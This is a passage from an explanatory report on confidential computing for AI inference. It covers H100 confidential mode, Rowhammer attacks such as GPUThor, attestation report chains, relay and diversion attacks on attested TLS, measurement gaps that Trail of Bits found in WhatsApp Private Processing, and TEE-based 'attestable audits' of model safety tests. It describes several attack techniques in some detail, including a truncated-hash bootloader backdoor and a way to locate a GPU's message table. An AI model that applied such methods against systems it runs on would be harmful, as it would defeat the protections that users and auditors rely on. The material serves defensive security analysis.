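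The team could not observe the GPU's security processors directly, so they added code to NVIDIA's open driver to record its traffic and checked the records against NVIDIA's patents. The patents are weak evidence of what NVIDIA built, because companies write patents broadly to cover many possible designs.

When Gu and colleagues scanned the H100's control registers with confidential mode off, about 80 per cent of the reads returned an error code. With the mode on, nearly all the reads returned zero, but 1,042 positions still returned values. A zero could therefore mean that the firewall is protecting a register or that no register exists at that address. This ambiguity makes the GPU harder for an attacker to map, but it also keeps a reviewer from working out how many real registers the firewall covers. The scan only read the registers, so it doesn't show what a host could do by writing to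 them. Gu and colleagues want NVIDIA to explain what the exposed registers do and why the host needs them.

### Six paths between the CVM and the GPU

The team found six paths that data takes between the CVM and the GPU. For each, they judged whether the host could learn something it shouldn't and whether it could interfere. "Low risk" in the table is their own rating for a weakness that might be exploitable.

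| Path | What it carries | Can the host learn anything? | Can the host interfere? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commands to the GSP | Requests to manage the GPU, and replies | Yes: message headers and queue positions | Possibly, low risk: it might reorder, repeat or drop commands |
| Memory transfers through the GSP | Blocks of driver data | Possibly, low risk: timing hints at size | No problem found |
| Memory-fault reports | Notices of faulty memory accesses | Possibly, low risk: when a fault occurs | No problem found |
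| Unified memory | Automatic movement of data between CPU and GPU memory | Yes: part of a command queue | Possibly, low risk: it might point the GPU to other commands |
| Memory wiping | Orders to erase freed memory | Yes: the orders themselves | Possibly, low risk: it might fake the signal that wiping is complete |
| CUDA | Weights, prompts, GPU programs and the commands that run them | Unknown | Unknown |

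The confirmed leaks exposed metadata, which is information about messages rather than their contents. None exposed a prompt, an answer or a model weight.

The most detailed finding is that the driver encrypts the contents of the commands it sends to the GSP, the processor that manages the GPU, but leaves their headers readable. The team, which identified 1,588 types of command, also found a readable table of 129 addresses that shows where each message sits in memory. The table's first entry is its own address, so a host can find the table by checking the start of every 4-kilobyte page for a number that matches the page's own address. In the test machine's 64 GB of memory, this takes about 16.8 million checks, which is little work for a server.

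Once it has the table, the host can follow the driver's requests as they happen. If a message takes up more than one slot in the queue, the host can also guess the type of command with high accuracy. It cannot read or forge the contents, but it might change the markers that show which message comes next, making the GPU skip or repeat a command.

The timing leak is weaker. An observer could tell large transfers from small ones but could not learn what was in them. The team logged 4,394 memory transfers over the life of a CVM (453 reads and 3,941 writes). Transfers of 8 to 256 bytes all took about the same time, while those of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer.

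In the unified-memory path, the host might redirect the GPU to a different list of commands. SEC2, the processor that receives them, checks a signature on each command and should reject any that the host has altered. The wiping path protects commands in a similar way, but it doesn't protect SEC2's signal that wiping is complete. A host that faked this signal could lead the driver to treat memory as erased when it still held old data. The firewall would still keep the host from reading that data, so the main danger would probably be to programs sharing the same CVM.

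These leaks are much less serious than those from an unprotected GPU. Before confidential mode existed, researchers reconstructed whole AI models by recording traffic on the memory and PCIe buses. Gu and colleagues expect encryption to make that harder. They recommend encrypting the metadata too, and either making every transfer take the same time or adding random delays.

The CUDA path matters most, but outside testers could judge it least because its software is closed. Asad and Grunseid's count of decrypted data on a Blackwell GPU makes a large leak of outgoing data unlikely. It does not rule out a small leak, and a few unprotected bytes could be enough to expose a key.

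Gu and colleagues reported all their findings to NVIDIA's security team, but the paper includes no reply from the company. Its appendix still lists why SEC2 cannot encrypt as a question for NVIDIA. Newer drivers create a separate encryption key for wiping orders but do not yet use it, and the team thinks NVIDIA may plan to encrypt these orders later.

### Changing memory without touching it

NVIDIA leaves the H100's memory unencrypted because an attacker would have to open the sealed package to reach it. But Rowhammer can change memory using software alone. Memory chips store each bit as a small electric charge in tightly packed rows of cells. If a program reads one row rapidly enough, charge leaks into the neighbouring rows and some of their bits flip between 0 and 1. The program does not need permission to access the rows it changes.

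Researchers at the University of Toronto first did this on an NVIDIA GPU in 2025. *GPUHammer* (2025) reports up to eight flipped bits on an RTX A6000, a workstation card. Tom's Hardware reported that the attack cut an AI model's accuracy from 80 per cent to 0.1 per cent. NVIDIA urged customers to turn on error-correcting code (ECC), according to The Hacker News (2025). ECC stores extra bits with the data so the GPU can repair one flipped bit in a block and detect two.

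In August 2026 the Toronto group published GPUThor, a Rowhammer attack that defeats the GPU memory's error correction (ECC). The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* explains that the GPU merges repeated requests for the same address, which had weakened earlier attacks, so the team read different parts of the same row instead. They also found that the memory's built-in defence acts only about once every 72 refresh cycles, and timed their reads to avoid it. With ECC off, an RTX A5000 produced 377,000 flipped bits per gigabyte.

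With ECC on, the team recorded 387 double errors, which the GPU detected but could not repair, and two triple errors. A triple error can look like a single one, and both times the GPU's correction produced a wrong value without warning. Such an error in a model's weights could go unnoticed indefinitely.

The attack can also corrupt the GPU's page tables and give an ordinary program full control of the host computer. The Next Web reports that this takeover worked on all four cards the team attacked successfully, while The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026) describes a demonstration on the A6000.

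| Attack | GPU | Memory | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | RTX A6000 | GDDR6 | Up to 8 flipped bits |
| GPUHammer | RTX 3080 | GDDR6 | None |
| GPUHammer | A100 | HBM | None |
| GPUThor | RTX A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000 | GDDR6 | Flipped bits, and errors that ECC could not repair |
| GPUThor | Other cards | GDDR6X, GDDR7 and HBM | None |

The four cards that GPUThor broke use GDDR6 memory, which sits in separate chips on the card. They belong to the Ampere generation, which predates NVIDIA's full confidential mode. Data-centre GPUs such as the A100 and H100 use HBM, which is stacked inside the package, and neither attack flipped a bit in HBM. Tom's Hardware reports that the H100's memory chips have built-in error correction. So GPUThor did not break confidential mode, and no result so far shows that it could.

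It is still unclear whether the A100 can be taken over. The Next Web cites a report that the GPUThor paper says this is possible because the A100 uses the same class of error correction. NVIDIA has not said whether this is right. The security company Kaspersky calls the researchers' argument about newer accelerators theoretical.

If someone found a way to flip bits on an H100, confidential mode would limit the damage in two ways. First, the attacker would need to run a program on the GPU, which normally serves only one CVM. A hostile host would therefore have to get code into that CVM, which could happen if the customer installed a malicious software package. Second, the GPU cannot access the CVM's private memory, so the attack that took over the host would not work in the same way against the CVM. But the weights and the conversation in the GPU's own memory would be exposed, with only error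 correction to protect them from unwanted changes.

### NVIDIA's notices

The Toronto team told NVIDIA about GPUThor on 29 April 2026, according to CyberInsider, and NVIDIA issued its notice on 21 August. NVIDIA recommends combining ECC with an IOMMU, hardware that restricts which parts of the server's memory a device can reach. It also advises customers to watch for memory errors and restrict untrusted programs. The researchers say a complete fix requires new hardware. OSG (2026), which coordinates shared computing for research, warned its members that updating the driver would not fully solve the problem.

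Another notice directly concerns confidential mode, but it describes a repair rather than an attack. NVIDIA can permanently switch off a faulty memory channel on some Hopper GPUs by programming fuses, which are one-way switches inside the chip. This changes the measurements in the GPU's attestation report, so a healthy, repaired GPU can fail attestation with some versions of the 550 driver. NVIDIA says these failures are not a security vulnerability, which is reasonable because the error is to reject a GPU that should be accepted. But false alarms can still weaken security if operators get used to ignoring them. A regulator who saw such a failure would need NVIDIA's help to tell a repaired GPU from a tampered one.

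### Sound design or too few testers?

Researchers broke SEV-SNP at least seven times in just over a year but have published no comparable break of the H100's confidential mode. This may be because the design is good. In the paths that Gu and colleagues could observe, the driver and the GPU encrypted the contents of commands and fault reports, and the firewall blocked access to the GPU's protected memory. NVIDIA also built the mode into its own chips and firmware, which outside researchers designing GPU protection could not do.

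The other explanation is that few people have been able to test the GPU. In August 2024, *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* noted that the H100's confidential mode was open only to selected users and that some of its software was unfinished, so the survey could discuss possible attacks but not test them. Rowhammer researchers also need another whole GPU for each new memory sample because, as the GPUHammer team explains, a GPU's memory is soldered in, while memory modules for ordinary processors are easy to swap.

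In *Using voltage glitching to unleash the A100 in my mining card*, Kate (2026), a hobbyist, describes an attack on an NVIDIA cryptocurrency mining card that was cheap enough to experiment on and contains the same chip as the A100. By disturbing the chip's power supply at the right moment, Kate could program any of its fuses. This turned an 8 GB card into the equivalent of an 80 GB A100 that ran about 1.2 times as fast as the retail version. The attack revealed a serious flaw in the fuse protection of the A100, NVIDIA's flagship before the H100. The chip is from the Ampere generation, and Kate did not test confidential mode or extract a key. But the finding is relevant to the H100 because it also relies on fuses, which hold the key that identifies each GPU.

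Attackers also have less reason to target the GPU while the CVM holds the same secrets and is easier to break, so a researcher looking for a practical attack would sensibly start with the AMD or Intel processor that runs the CVM.

How reassuring the thin record is depends on how likely testers were to find a flaw if there was one. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a part has a 50 per cent chance of containing a serious flaw, and that testers would find such a flaw with probability *d*. If they find nothing, the chance that the part is flawed falls to

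(1 − *d*) / (2 − *d*).

If testers would catch nine flaws in ten, finding none lowers the chance that a flaw exists from 50 per cent to about 9 per cent. If they would catch only two in ten, the chance falls only to 44 per cent, which is little reassurance.

The higher detection rate may be fair for the contents of commands that pass through the open driver, since the team could read the code and record the traffic. The lower rate seems closer to right for the CUDA libraries and the firmware on the GPU's security processors. NVIDIA's signature on that firmware doesn't help much. Gu, Stephen and colleagues (2025) point out in *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* that secure boot shows firmware is authentic but cannot guarantee that it is free of vulnerabilities.

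## What a signed attestation report proves

A valid attestation report proves only that someone with a key certified by the chip maker signed a given set of measurements and random number together. People usually want to know more, such as whether their prompt is safe on the server that receives it. Answering that requires further checks and assumptions.

An AMD report contains the measurement of the CVM's starting contents, firmware version numbers, an identifier for the chip, and settings such as whether the CVM's owner allowed debugging. It also has a 64-byte field called the report data, which software inside the CVM can set to any value. *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) points out that AMD's firmware signs this field without interpreting it.

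### From a random number to a decryption key

Suppose an AI company licenses a model to a customer to run on the customer's own server, which has an AMD processor with SEV-SNP and one H100. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* describes how to do this without letting the customer copy the model. The company gives the customer the encrypted weights and gives the decryption key to a key broker, a program that releases the key only to a machine that passes a check.

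The CPU steps below follow *TLS and TEEs*, in which Miladinovic, Djukic and Oina describe the procedure for Cocos AI, their platform for confidential AI computing. The GPU steps follow Gu and colleagues.

1. The broker sends the CVM a new random number. This catches a host that resends an old report. The broker has to trust only its own random-number generator.
2. A program in the CVM creates a pair of keys for this connection. It hashes the public key together with the random number and requests a report with that hash in the report data. The broker calculates the same hash and compares the two. This catches an attacker who substitutes another public key, provided that the software in the CVM keeps the private key secret.
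3. The broker checks the report's signature by following three AMD certificates, from the chip's own key through an intermediate key to AMD's root key. This catches a report signed with a key that AMD never certified. The broker has to trust AMD.
4. The broker compares the report with a policy that lists the expected measurement, the oldest acceptable firmware and the permitted settings. This catches altered software, outdated firmware and a CVM with debugging switched on. The broker has to trust whoever wrote the policy.
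5. The broker now has grounds to trust the software in the CVM, which includes a program that checks the GPU. The program collects five certificates. The GPU supplies those for its attestation key and its permanent identity key, and NVIDIA's driver supplies the provisioner, model and root certificates. The program replaces the driver's root certificate with its own copy, in case someone has tampered with the driver. This step catches an imitation GPU, and it relies on NVIDIA's certificate authority.
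6. The program asks NVIDIA's online service whether NVIDIA has revoked any of the certificates. This catches a key that NVIDIA knows to be stolen. The program has to trust NVIDIA to find out about thefts and to answer honestly.
7. The GPU sends a signed report with 64 measurement records, each containing a hash of some firmware or configuration. The program downloads NVIDIA's signed reference values for the driver and firmware versions in the report, checks the signatures on those files, and compares the hashes. A single mismatch means that the GPU fails. This catches altered firmware and wrong settings, but NVIDIA decides which values are right.
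8. If everything matches, the software in the CVM marks the GPU as ready, and the broker sends the decryption key. The CVM decrypts the weights in its private memory. A customer who starts different software still has the encrypted files but gets no key.

The broker becomes part of the TCB for the weights, because anyone who controls it can release the key without a check. Confidential AI therefore runs its broker in a CVM too. Sardar and colleagues quote a related statement from Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, that confidential computing does not remove a customer's dependence on other services, such as those that manage identities and keys.

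### Five conclusions people draw

After a successful check, people tend to believe five things about the machine. The report supports some of them better than others.

| Conclusion | Evidence in the report | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The chip is genuine | A signature from a certified key | Someone may have copied the key out of the chip |
| It is up to date | Firmware version numbers | The maker may not know about a flaw or may not have fixed it |
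| It is the machine I am talking to | Whatever the software put in the report data | The connection may end at another machine |
| It is in the place I think | At most, an identifier for the chip | The identifier does not include a location |
| It still runs what was measured | A measurement from launch | Something may have changed since |

### Stolen keys and revocation

A signature looks the same whether the key is inside a chip or on a thief's laptop. A forged report like those in TEE.fail can therefore match any policy, and it works from anywhere until the chip maker revokes the key.

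Revocation depends on someone noticing the theft, which is hard because the original key stays in the chip and the server keeps running normally. The manufacturer then has to work out which chip the key was copied from, and verifiers have to check whether the key has been revoked. Cocos AI's policy file has a setting for checking AMD's revocation list.

The revocation query for the GPU's certificate also travels over a network that the host may control. The host cannot forge NVIDIA's signed answer, but it can block it. If the checking program accepts the GPU when no answer arrives, the host can get a GPU with a revoked certificate accepted by blocking the answer. If the program requires an answer, the host can stop the service at will, and an outage at NVIDIA can also stop it.

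A firmware update sometimes limits the damage from a stolen signing key. AMD's firmware derives a chip's signing key from secrets in the chip and the firmware's version, so an update gives the chip a new key. A checker that requires the new version will then reject anything signed with the old key. But a thief who can repeat the theft after the update will get the new key too.

Revocation also casts doubt on older reports. Suppose a regulator collects a report from the same GPU every week for a year, and in December NVIDIA revokes the GPU's certificate because someone stole its key. The random numbers let the regulator date each report, but usually nobody knows when the theft happened, so the whole year's reports become suspect.

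### Relay attacks: is this the machine I am talking to?

The CVM in the licensing example receives its key over TLS, the protocol that encrypts most web traffic. A TLS connection starts with a handshake, in which the client and server exchange random numbers and public values and calculate a shared secret. They use the secret to make keys for the rest of the handshake and then for the application's data. Attested TLS adds an attestation report to this process so the client can check the server's software as well as its name.

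In a relay attack, the attacker sits between the client and a genuine CVM. The client sends its random number, which the attacker forwards to the CVM. The CVM returns a valid report containing that number, and the attacker passes the report to the client. The report is real and current, but the client's encrypted connection ends at the attacker's machine, so a user would send their medical question to the attacker, and a key broker would send the attacker the key to the weights.

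As early as 2018, *Integrating Remote Attestation with Transport Layer Security* warned that a compromised machine could present evidence about a different machine, and recommended tying the report to the connection. The hard part has been choosing what to put in the report data to make that tie.

*Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)* (Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet, 2026) used ProVerif, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for attacks, to test seven choices of values for reports sent during the handshake. None was enough to prevent a relay. Four of the choices were single values: the random number in the client's opening TLS message, a separate random number for attestation, the server's public key, and an early exporter, which both sides calculate from the client's opening message. The other three combined these values.

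A random number alone fails because the attacker can forward it. Adding the server's public key makes the attack harder because the client can confirm that the machine at the other end has the matching private key, which the attacker must first steal from the CVM. Cocos AI used both and was still vulnerable. MITRE's official record of the flaw, *CoCoS attested TLS is vulnerable to relay attacks* (2026), lists physical access, side channels and transient execution attacks (which exploit a processor's guesses about what to do next) as ways to steal the key.

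An attacker may be able to get a CVM's key without a general break of its memory. Sardar and colleagues point out that an outside system may have supplied the key, or that a bug in the program may leak it. A poor random-number generator may also make the key predictable. Some AMD Zen 5 processors could return insufficiently random values while signalling success, although nobody has shown that this exposed a particular attested TLS product. One could still object that an attacker who can steal a key from a CVM could probably steal the prompts too. This objection has some force, especially for Cocos AI, which creates a new key for every connection. Miladinovic and colleagues say that its design is secure if the key never leaves the TEE.

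Miladinovic and colleagues accept the main criticism, that attestation should add a layer of protection but adds none in this design once the key has leaked.

### The products and how serious the flaw is

The researchers found the weakness in several products, including one that handles private AI requests for WhatsApp.

| System | What the report was tied to | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Cocos AI | A random number and the public key | The developers acknowledged the flaw publicly in February 2026 and had no patch when the official record appeared in March |
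| Contrast, from Edgeless Systems | A random number and the public key | The company published notices in July and August 2026 |
| Meta's Private Processing | At first only the random number from the TLS handshake; later designs added the public key | Still vulnerable in September 2026, according to Sardar and colleagues |
| Sample code from the Confidential Computing Consortium | A random number and the public key | The project archived the code in July 2026 |
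| Privasys | Not tied to the TLS connection in the affected mode | The company moved to attestation after the handshake in September 2026 |

The security company Trail of Bits had audited Meta's system but missed the relay attack. Miladinovic and colleagues note that the audit didn't use formal methods such as ProVerif. A relay attack doesn't require a mistake in any single line of code, so a code reviewer could easily overlook it.

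On AMD servers, a simpler fault in Cocos AI also let its software accept a report with empty or missing report data, so a client might skip the comparison in step 2 without knowing it.

By September 2026, Sardar and colleagues had counted 14 public notices about attestation during the handshake, though three of them describe the same flaw in Cocos AI. They compare that flaw's severity score of 7.5 out of 10 with 5.9 for Fabricked and conclude that attested TLS is among the weakest links in confidential computing. The scores are poor evidence for this, because Fabricked, despite its lower score, gave a malicious host full read and write access to a CVM's memory, according to Tom's Hardware, and TEE.fail has no score because it is a physical attack. The March record for Cocos AI also listed no known exploitation.

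*The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, from the confidential computing software vendor Anjuna, objects to headlines that called the technology's core trust mechanism broken. It argues that developers need to replace one way of tying a report to a connection, and that the rest of the technology is still sound. This is a fair description of the flaw, since a relay attack uses a valid report. But in such an attack, a client that relied on the faulty method would still have sent its secrets to the wrong machine.

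### Diversion attacks: is it in the place I think?

A diversion attack redirects the client to a machine that the attacker has compromised. IETF's *RATS Security Considerations* (2026), a draft from an internet standards body, explains that the attacker needs control of the network and the attestation key of "any machine in the world". The attacker uses this key, which could come from an old second-hand server, to impersonate the client's usual cloud provider.

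Tying the report to the connection doesn't prevent this, because the client is connected to the machine that the report describes, even though that machine is the wrong one. *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*, by Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, found diversion attacks on Intel's RA-TLS, which prepares its evidence before the handshake, and on a draft standard that sends evidence during it.

Contrast was exposed in the same way. According to OffSeq's *Contrast before 1.16.0 is susceptible to remote attestation relay attacks* (2026), it accepted any valid report with the right firmware and software, whichever machine had produced it. An attacker who controlled the network could carry out what the notice calls a relay attack with secrets from a single server of their own. Sardar and colleagues still listed Contrast as vulnerable earlier in September, while the notice, dated 27 September,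 lists only versions before 1.16.0.

A list of approved chip identifiers, like the one in Sakurai's TEE Anchor, lets the client reject a stranger's machine. Sakurai argues that such a list also helps against relay attacks, because an attacker who can't physically reach the approved machines will struggle to steal their TLS keys. The argument holds for keys stolen with an interposer but not for keys leaked through a side channel or a software bug, which an attacker may exploit remotely. Participants in the IETF's discussions have also asked how a client would get the correct identifiers.

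### Attesting after the handshake

The IETF has set up a working group, SEAT (Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport), to standardise how attestation reports are sent over a TLS connection. According to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026), the group is building formal verification into its standards. One vulnerable draft was withdrawn by its authors in July 2026.

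Sardar and colleagues describe three levels at which a design can tie a report to a connection:

- Level 1 ties it to the shared secret from the handshake.
- Level 2 ties it to the key that encrypts the client's last handshake message.
- Level 3 ties it to the key that encrypts the client's application data, such as a prompt.

Each level includes the ones below it. Miladinovic and colleagues report that none of the existing designs reached even level 1, and they planned to adopt a fix from the researchers that would reach level 2. By July, Sardar and colleagues were arguing that level 2 is not enough, because the client has not yet authenticated the server when the two sides create that key. They say a report sent during the handshake can't do better than level 2.

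One defense against a relay attack is to finish the handshake first, then request a report that depends on the connection's final secret. A relay attacker has separate connections to the client and the genuine CVM, each with a different secret, so the CVM's report would contain the wrong value for the client's connection and the client would reject it. The encrypted connection is already open at this point, so the client must keep the application from sending secrets until the check is complete.

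In March, Sardar (2026) listed no known attacks on attestation after the handshake. Sardar helped write the draft that proposes this approach, which has been in use for less time than the designs it would replace. Other engineers want to keep a report during the handshake and add more afterwards. Sardar and colleagues reply that most services need repeated attestation anyway, so the early report only adds complexity.

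Researchers are also trying other ways to tie the report to the right machine. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) presents TLSLatch, which ties a report to the receiving end of the current connection without changing the application or its TLS software. *PRA-TLS* (2026) uses a key that two TEEs can both derive only if they run on the same machine. One TEE encrypts the client's random number with this key, and the other tries to decrypt it. If an attacker has forwarded the request to another machine, the keys differ and the decryption fails.

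Even a report perfectly tied to a regulator's connection covers only that connection. A developer could keep one approved machine for inspections and serve the public from others, and every report the regulator received would still be genuine.

### Joining the CPU and GPU reports

The licensing check bases one decision on two reports, but no single signature covers both. TEE.fail used this gap in its forgery.

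Software in the CVM can join the reports by putting a hash of the GPU's report into the CPU's report data:

report data = H(random number ‖ public key ‖ GPU report)

H is the hash function, and ‖ means concatenation. The CPU's signature then also covers the GPU's evidence, so if the host later swaps in another GPU's report, the hash will no longer match the signed one. The broker also gets the GPU's report, so it can repeat the comparison with NVIDIA's reference values instead of relying on the CVM's verdict.

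This would not have stopped the TEE.fail forgery, because someone with a stolen CPU key can sign a report containing the hash of any GPU report. The joined evidence can therefore be trusted only if the CPU's key is secure. In the process that Gu and colleagues describe, the GPU does not check the CVM that checks it, so a genuine GPU will work with a fake CVM.

### Does it still run what was measured?

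AMD's security processor measures a CVM when it starts. If an attacker later exploits a bug to take over the inference engine, the launch measurement stays the same, so a new report with a new random number will still match the policy. Repeated checks can detect a CVM restarted with different software or a key the manufacturer has since revoked, but not an intruder in a running program.

Software that starts after launch may not appear in the report. Confidential AI runs many customer programs inside one large CVM, and the launch measurement covers only the program that starts them, so different customer programs on the same server produce the same measurement. If the key broker had relied on that measurement alone, any program on the server could have requested another's secrets, including the key to someone else's model. Confidential AI had to identify each program separately before its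 broker could release keys safely.

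## From a matching hash to a claim about the AI system

A matching measurement shows which bytes a machine loaded, but not what those bytes do. A program that sends every conversation to the company would match its own reference value, just as a program that deletes them all would match its own.

Suppose that a company promises that its chatbot keeps no logs. A checker who already has a matching hash still needs to know four things:

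1. Someone competent has read the source code and found that it keeps no logs.
2. This source code produces the program with this hash.
3. The measurement covers everything that can change what the program does.
4. Nothing has changed since the machine started.

Verifying a claim about a particular model, such as that it passed a safety test, also requires evidence about its weights. Companies often load them after the CVM has started, so the launch measurement doesn't include them.

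### What the measurement leaves out

Measurement completeness means that the measurement covers everything that can change the program's behaviour. This includes much besides the program's own code, such as settings files and descriptions of the server's hardware. If the host can change one of these without changing the measurement, it can alter the program's behaviour while the attestation report still matches.

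The most detailed public test of this is an audit of WhatsApp's Private Processing, which summarises users' messages with a language model. Meta runs it in CVMs on AMD processors with SEV-SNP, attached to NVIDIA H100s, and promises that nobody at Meta can read the messages. Before the launch, Meta hired Trail of Bits to look for ways around that promise. Six consultants with full access to the source code reviewed the system in February 2025. *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review* (Hess, Hussain et al., 2025) lists 28 findings, eight of high severity.

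One of the eight concerned a disk image that the host gave each CVM at start-up. The measurement did not cover this disk, which held a file of environment variables (settings that Linux passes to a program when it starts). One variable, LD_PRELOAD, makes Linux load extra code into the program. A Meta engineer with access to the host could have used it to run their own code inside the CVM and copy users' messages. The CVM accepted any file whose name ended in ".json" in the folder for transparency proofs, the files that show the software is on a public list, so the engineer could have stored the malicious code there.

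Another high-severity finding involved ACPI tables, which describe a computer's hardware to its operating system and can contain small programs. The hypervisor supplied these tables, and the measurement didn't cover them either. The auditors added a table for a fake device, with a start-up program that wrote a number they chose into the CVM's memory.

Meta fixed these problems in different ways. It added the hash of the expected ACPI tables to the launch measurement, so altered tables no longer match that hash. It left the environment variables unmeasured but restricted them to a fixed list, with short values containing only letters, digits and a few harmless symbols. Both approaches can work, because an input doesn't need to be measured if it can't do any damage.

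The audit's findings about the link between the hash and the software's behaviour were:

| Finding | Severity | What an insider could have done | Status after the fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmeasured environment variables | High | Run code inside the CVM | Resolved |
| Unmeasured ACPI tables | High | Read and change the CVM's memory | Resolved |
| No check of the GPU's attestation | High | Substitute a device that records data | Resolved |
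| Outsiders cannot rebuild the CVM image | High | Hide a backdoor in a published image | Partly resolved |
| Apps accept entries from the wrong log | High | Approve malicious software through an unwatched test log | Resolved |
| Unnecessary input ports | Medium | Put data from the host into the CVM's memory | Resolved |
| Hashes of private files ignore file names | Low | Make the CVM use one file in place of another | Unresolved |
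| A failed check does not stop start-up | Low | Load model files or prompts that are not in the log | Resolved |
| Log entries never expire | Informational | Bring back an old version with a known flaw | Resolved |

The other three high-severity findings concerned old reports, false firmware versions and reports from machines outside Meta's control. Meta resolved 16 of the 28 findings, partly resolved four and left eight unresolved, all of low or informational severity.

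Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) attributes the problems to how Meta built and deployed the system, not to the idea of a TEE. That seems fair, but it doesn't help a user, who could not have detected the unmeasured inputs from an attestation report. Someone has to list everything that enters the CVM and work out what each input can do, and no one can be sure the list is complete. heise online's *Writing Help* counts another 21 findings from a separate audit by NCC Group, a security company.

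Meta has since changed how it loads its software. According to the October 2026 version of Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp Overview* (2025), the launch measurement covers the base system, and an attestation agent inside the CVM then checks the application and adds the evidence to the report. The application runs in a container, which is meant to isolate it from the base system. Hess and colleagues reviewed the plan for this design and warned that an attacker who broke out of the container could produce reports with false measurements of the application. AMD's hardware would still sign these reports.

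### From source code to hash

Compiling the same source code twice can produce different files, for example because the compiler includes the date. A reproducible build removes such differences, so anyone can compile the published source and compare the resulting file's hash with the one in the attestation report. Intel makes this possible for the TDX module. Without a reproducible build, a reviewer who has read the source still has to trust the company's claim that this source produced the program on the server.

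At the time of the audit, Meta's engineers compiled the CVM's bootloader by hand and kept it in an internal storage area. Hess and colleagues describe how one engineer could have exploited this. The bootloader checks the hashes of the files it starts, which are 32 bytes long. The engineer replaces it with a version that compares only the first four bytes, and Meta publishes the new image without noticing. Finding a malicious file whose hash matches all 32 bytes would take about 2²⁵⁶ attempts, which is impossible. Matching four bytes takes about

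2³² ≈ 4.3 billion attempts,

which an ordinary computer can manage. The altered bootloader would behave normally in tests, and every later report would match the published hash. Meta now builds its images automatically from recorded sources, which makes this much harder to do unnoticed. By the end of the fix review, however, outsiders still could not rebuild a whole image.

A transparency log is a public list of the hashes of every release. The user's app won't connect to software that isn't on the list, so the company can't secretly give one user a special version. The log forces the company to put any malicious version where researchers might find it, but it doesn't show that the software is safe. Hess and colleagues applied a standard they call "eventual transparency", which allows malicious code as long as someone will probably discover it. The risk of discovery may deter a company that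 cares about its reputation, but discovery comes too late for anyone whose messages the company has already copied.

Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, keeps Meta's log and signs each entry. Hess and colleagues noted that the entries were not linked, so Cloudflare and Meta together could rewrite the log's history or show different histories to different people. Including the previous value in each new one would prevent this:

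Dₙ₊₁ = H(Dₙ ‖ new entry)

D is the log's current value and H is the hash function. Two people with the same latest value would then know they had seen the same history. Meta left this finding unresolved, and in October 2026 it still described the log as "a simple log maintained by a third party".

Researchers also need the software itself, not only its hash. Meta releases a new base image every week, but it may withhold an image from researchers for up to about 90 days if the image fixes a flaw that is still secret. By then, Meta could have replaced the image a dozen times.

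### What Apple, Meta and Google let outsiders check

Apple's Private Cloud Compute handles requests that are too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. In *11th June 2024*, Willison (2024) quotes Apple's promise to publish the software image of every production build and list it in a tamper-proof log. Apple devices send data only to servers that attest to running listed software. According to MacRumors' *Apple Shares Private Cloud Compute Virtual Research Environment, Provides Bounties for Vulnerabilities* (2024), researchers can start a release in a virtual machine on a Mac, modify it and watch how it behaves. Apple published the source code of only some components, so researchers have to work out what the rest do from the compiled program. According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the system cannot load additional software while it is running. This makes the launch measurement more informative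 than in a system that loads its application later.

The original service runs on Apple's own chips. In June 2026, Apple extended it to Google's data centres, where it runs on Intel processors with TDX, NVIDIA GPUs and Google's Titan security chip. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* includes even the host's software in the TCB and promises to publish it, because a malicious host could attack the CVM through side channels. Apple also keeps a ledger of every server in the Google fleet. For components that could leak user data, it requires attestation from at least two independent vendors. This should make a forgery like TEE.fail's harder, because a stolen Intel key would no longer be enough. Apple planned to phase in these protections during a summer preview, and in July InfoQ (2026) reported that an updated security guide was still to come.

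Google's Private AI Compute, announced in November 2025, uses AMD hardware for its ordinary processors and runs the language model on Google's own AI chips, called TPUs. Google describes the protection on its TPUs as "comparable to a typical TEE". Google designs the TPU, writes the software and runs the data centre, so a user who distrusts Google has little independent evidence about the part that handles the prompt. NCC Group (2025) spent 100 person-days reviewing the system, including the TPU platform but excluding the AMD-based confidential computing platform.

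| Service | Hardware to trust | What the company publishes | How outsiders can test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple, in its own data centres | Apple chips | Every production image, a log, and source code for some components | Run and modify releases on a Mac |
| Apple, in Google's data centres | Intel, NVIDIA and Google chips | All compiled software, according to Apple's plans | Use live servers in a research mode, also planned |
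| Meta Private Processing | AMD processors and NVIDIA GPUs | Compiled software for eligible researchers, and a log | Run the software in conditions close to production |
| Google Private AI Compute | AMD processors and Google TPUs | A technical brief and a ledger | NCC Group has reviewed parts of it |

Apple gives outsiders the most material to examine, but neither Apple nor Meta has published enough for them to rebuild a complete image from source. Users therefore rely on researchers to find problems in the compiled code.

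### Running a safety test inside a TEE

A privacy promise is about what the software does with data, but a regulator may want evidence about the model, such as its score on a safety test. In such a test, as in Google DeepMind's double-blind pilot, the developer wants to keep the weights secret, and the auditor wants to keep the questions secret so that the developer can't train the model to answer them.

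*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth et al., 2025) proposes running the test in a TEE that neither side can look into. The TEE starts from a published image, and the developer and auditor each check its attestation report. The developer then sends it the encrypted weights, and the auditor sends it the encrypted test program and questions. The TEE runs the test in a sandbox, which keeps the program from interfering with anything outside it. The TEE then publishes a signed statement containing the score and the hashes of the model, test program and questions.

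When the model later serves the public, another TEE checks that the weights have the same hash before it loads them. Each user can then receive a signed statement linking the prompt and the answer to the tested model and its score.

The team built a prototype on Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's TEE, which had no GPU. They used Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model, and stored its weights as 4-bit numbers to save memory. They ran 500 prompts from each of three tests covering general knowledge, summarising and toxic language.

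| Setup | Weights | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens | General-knowledge score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
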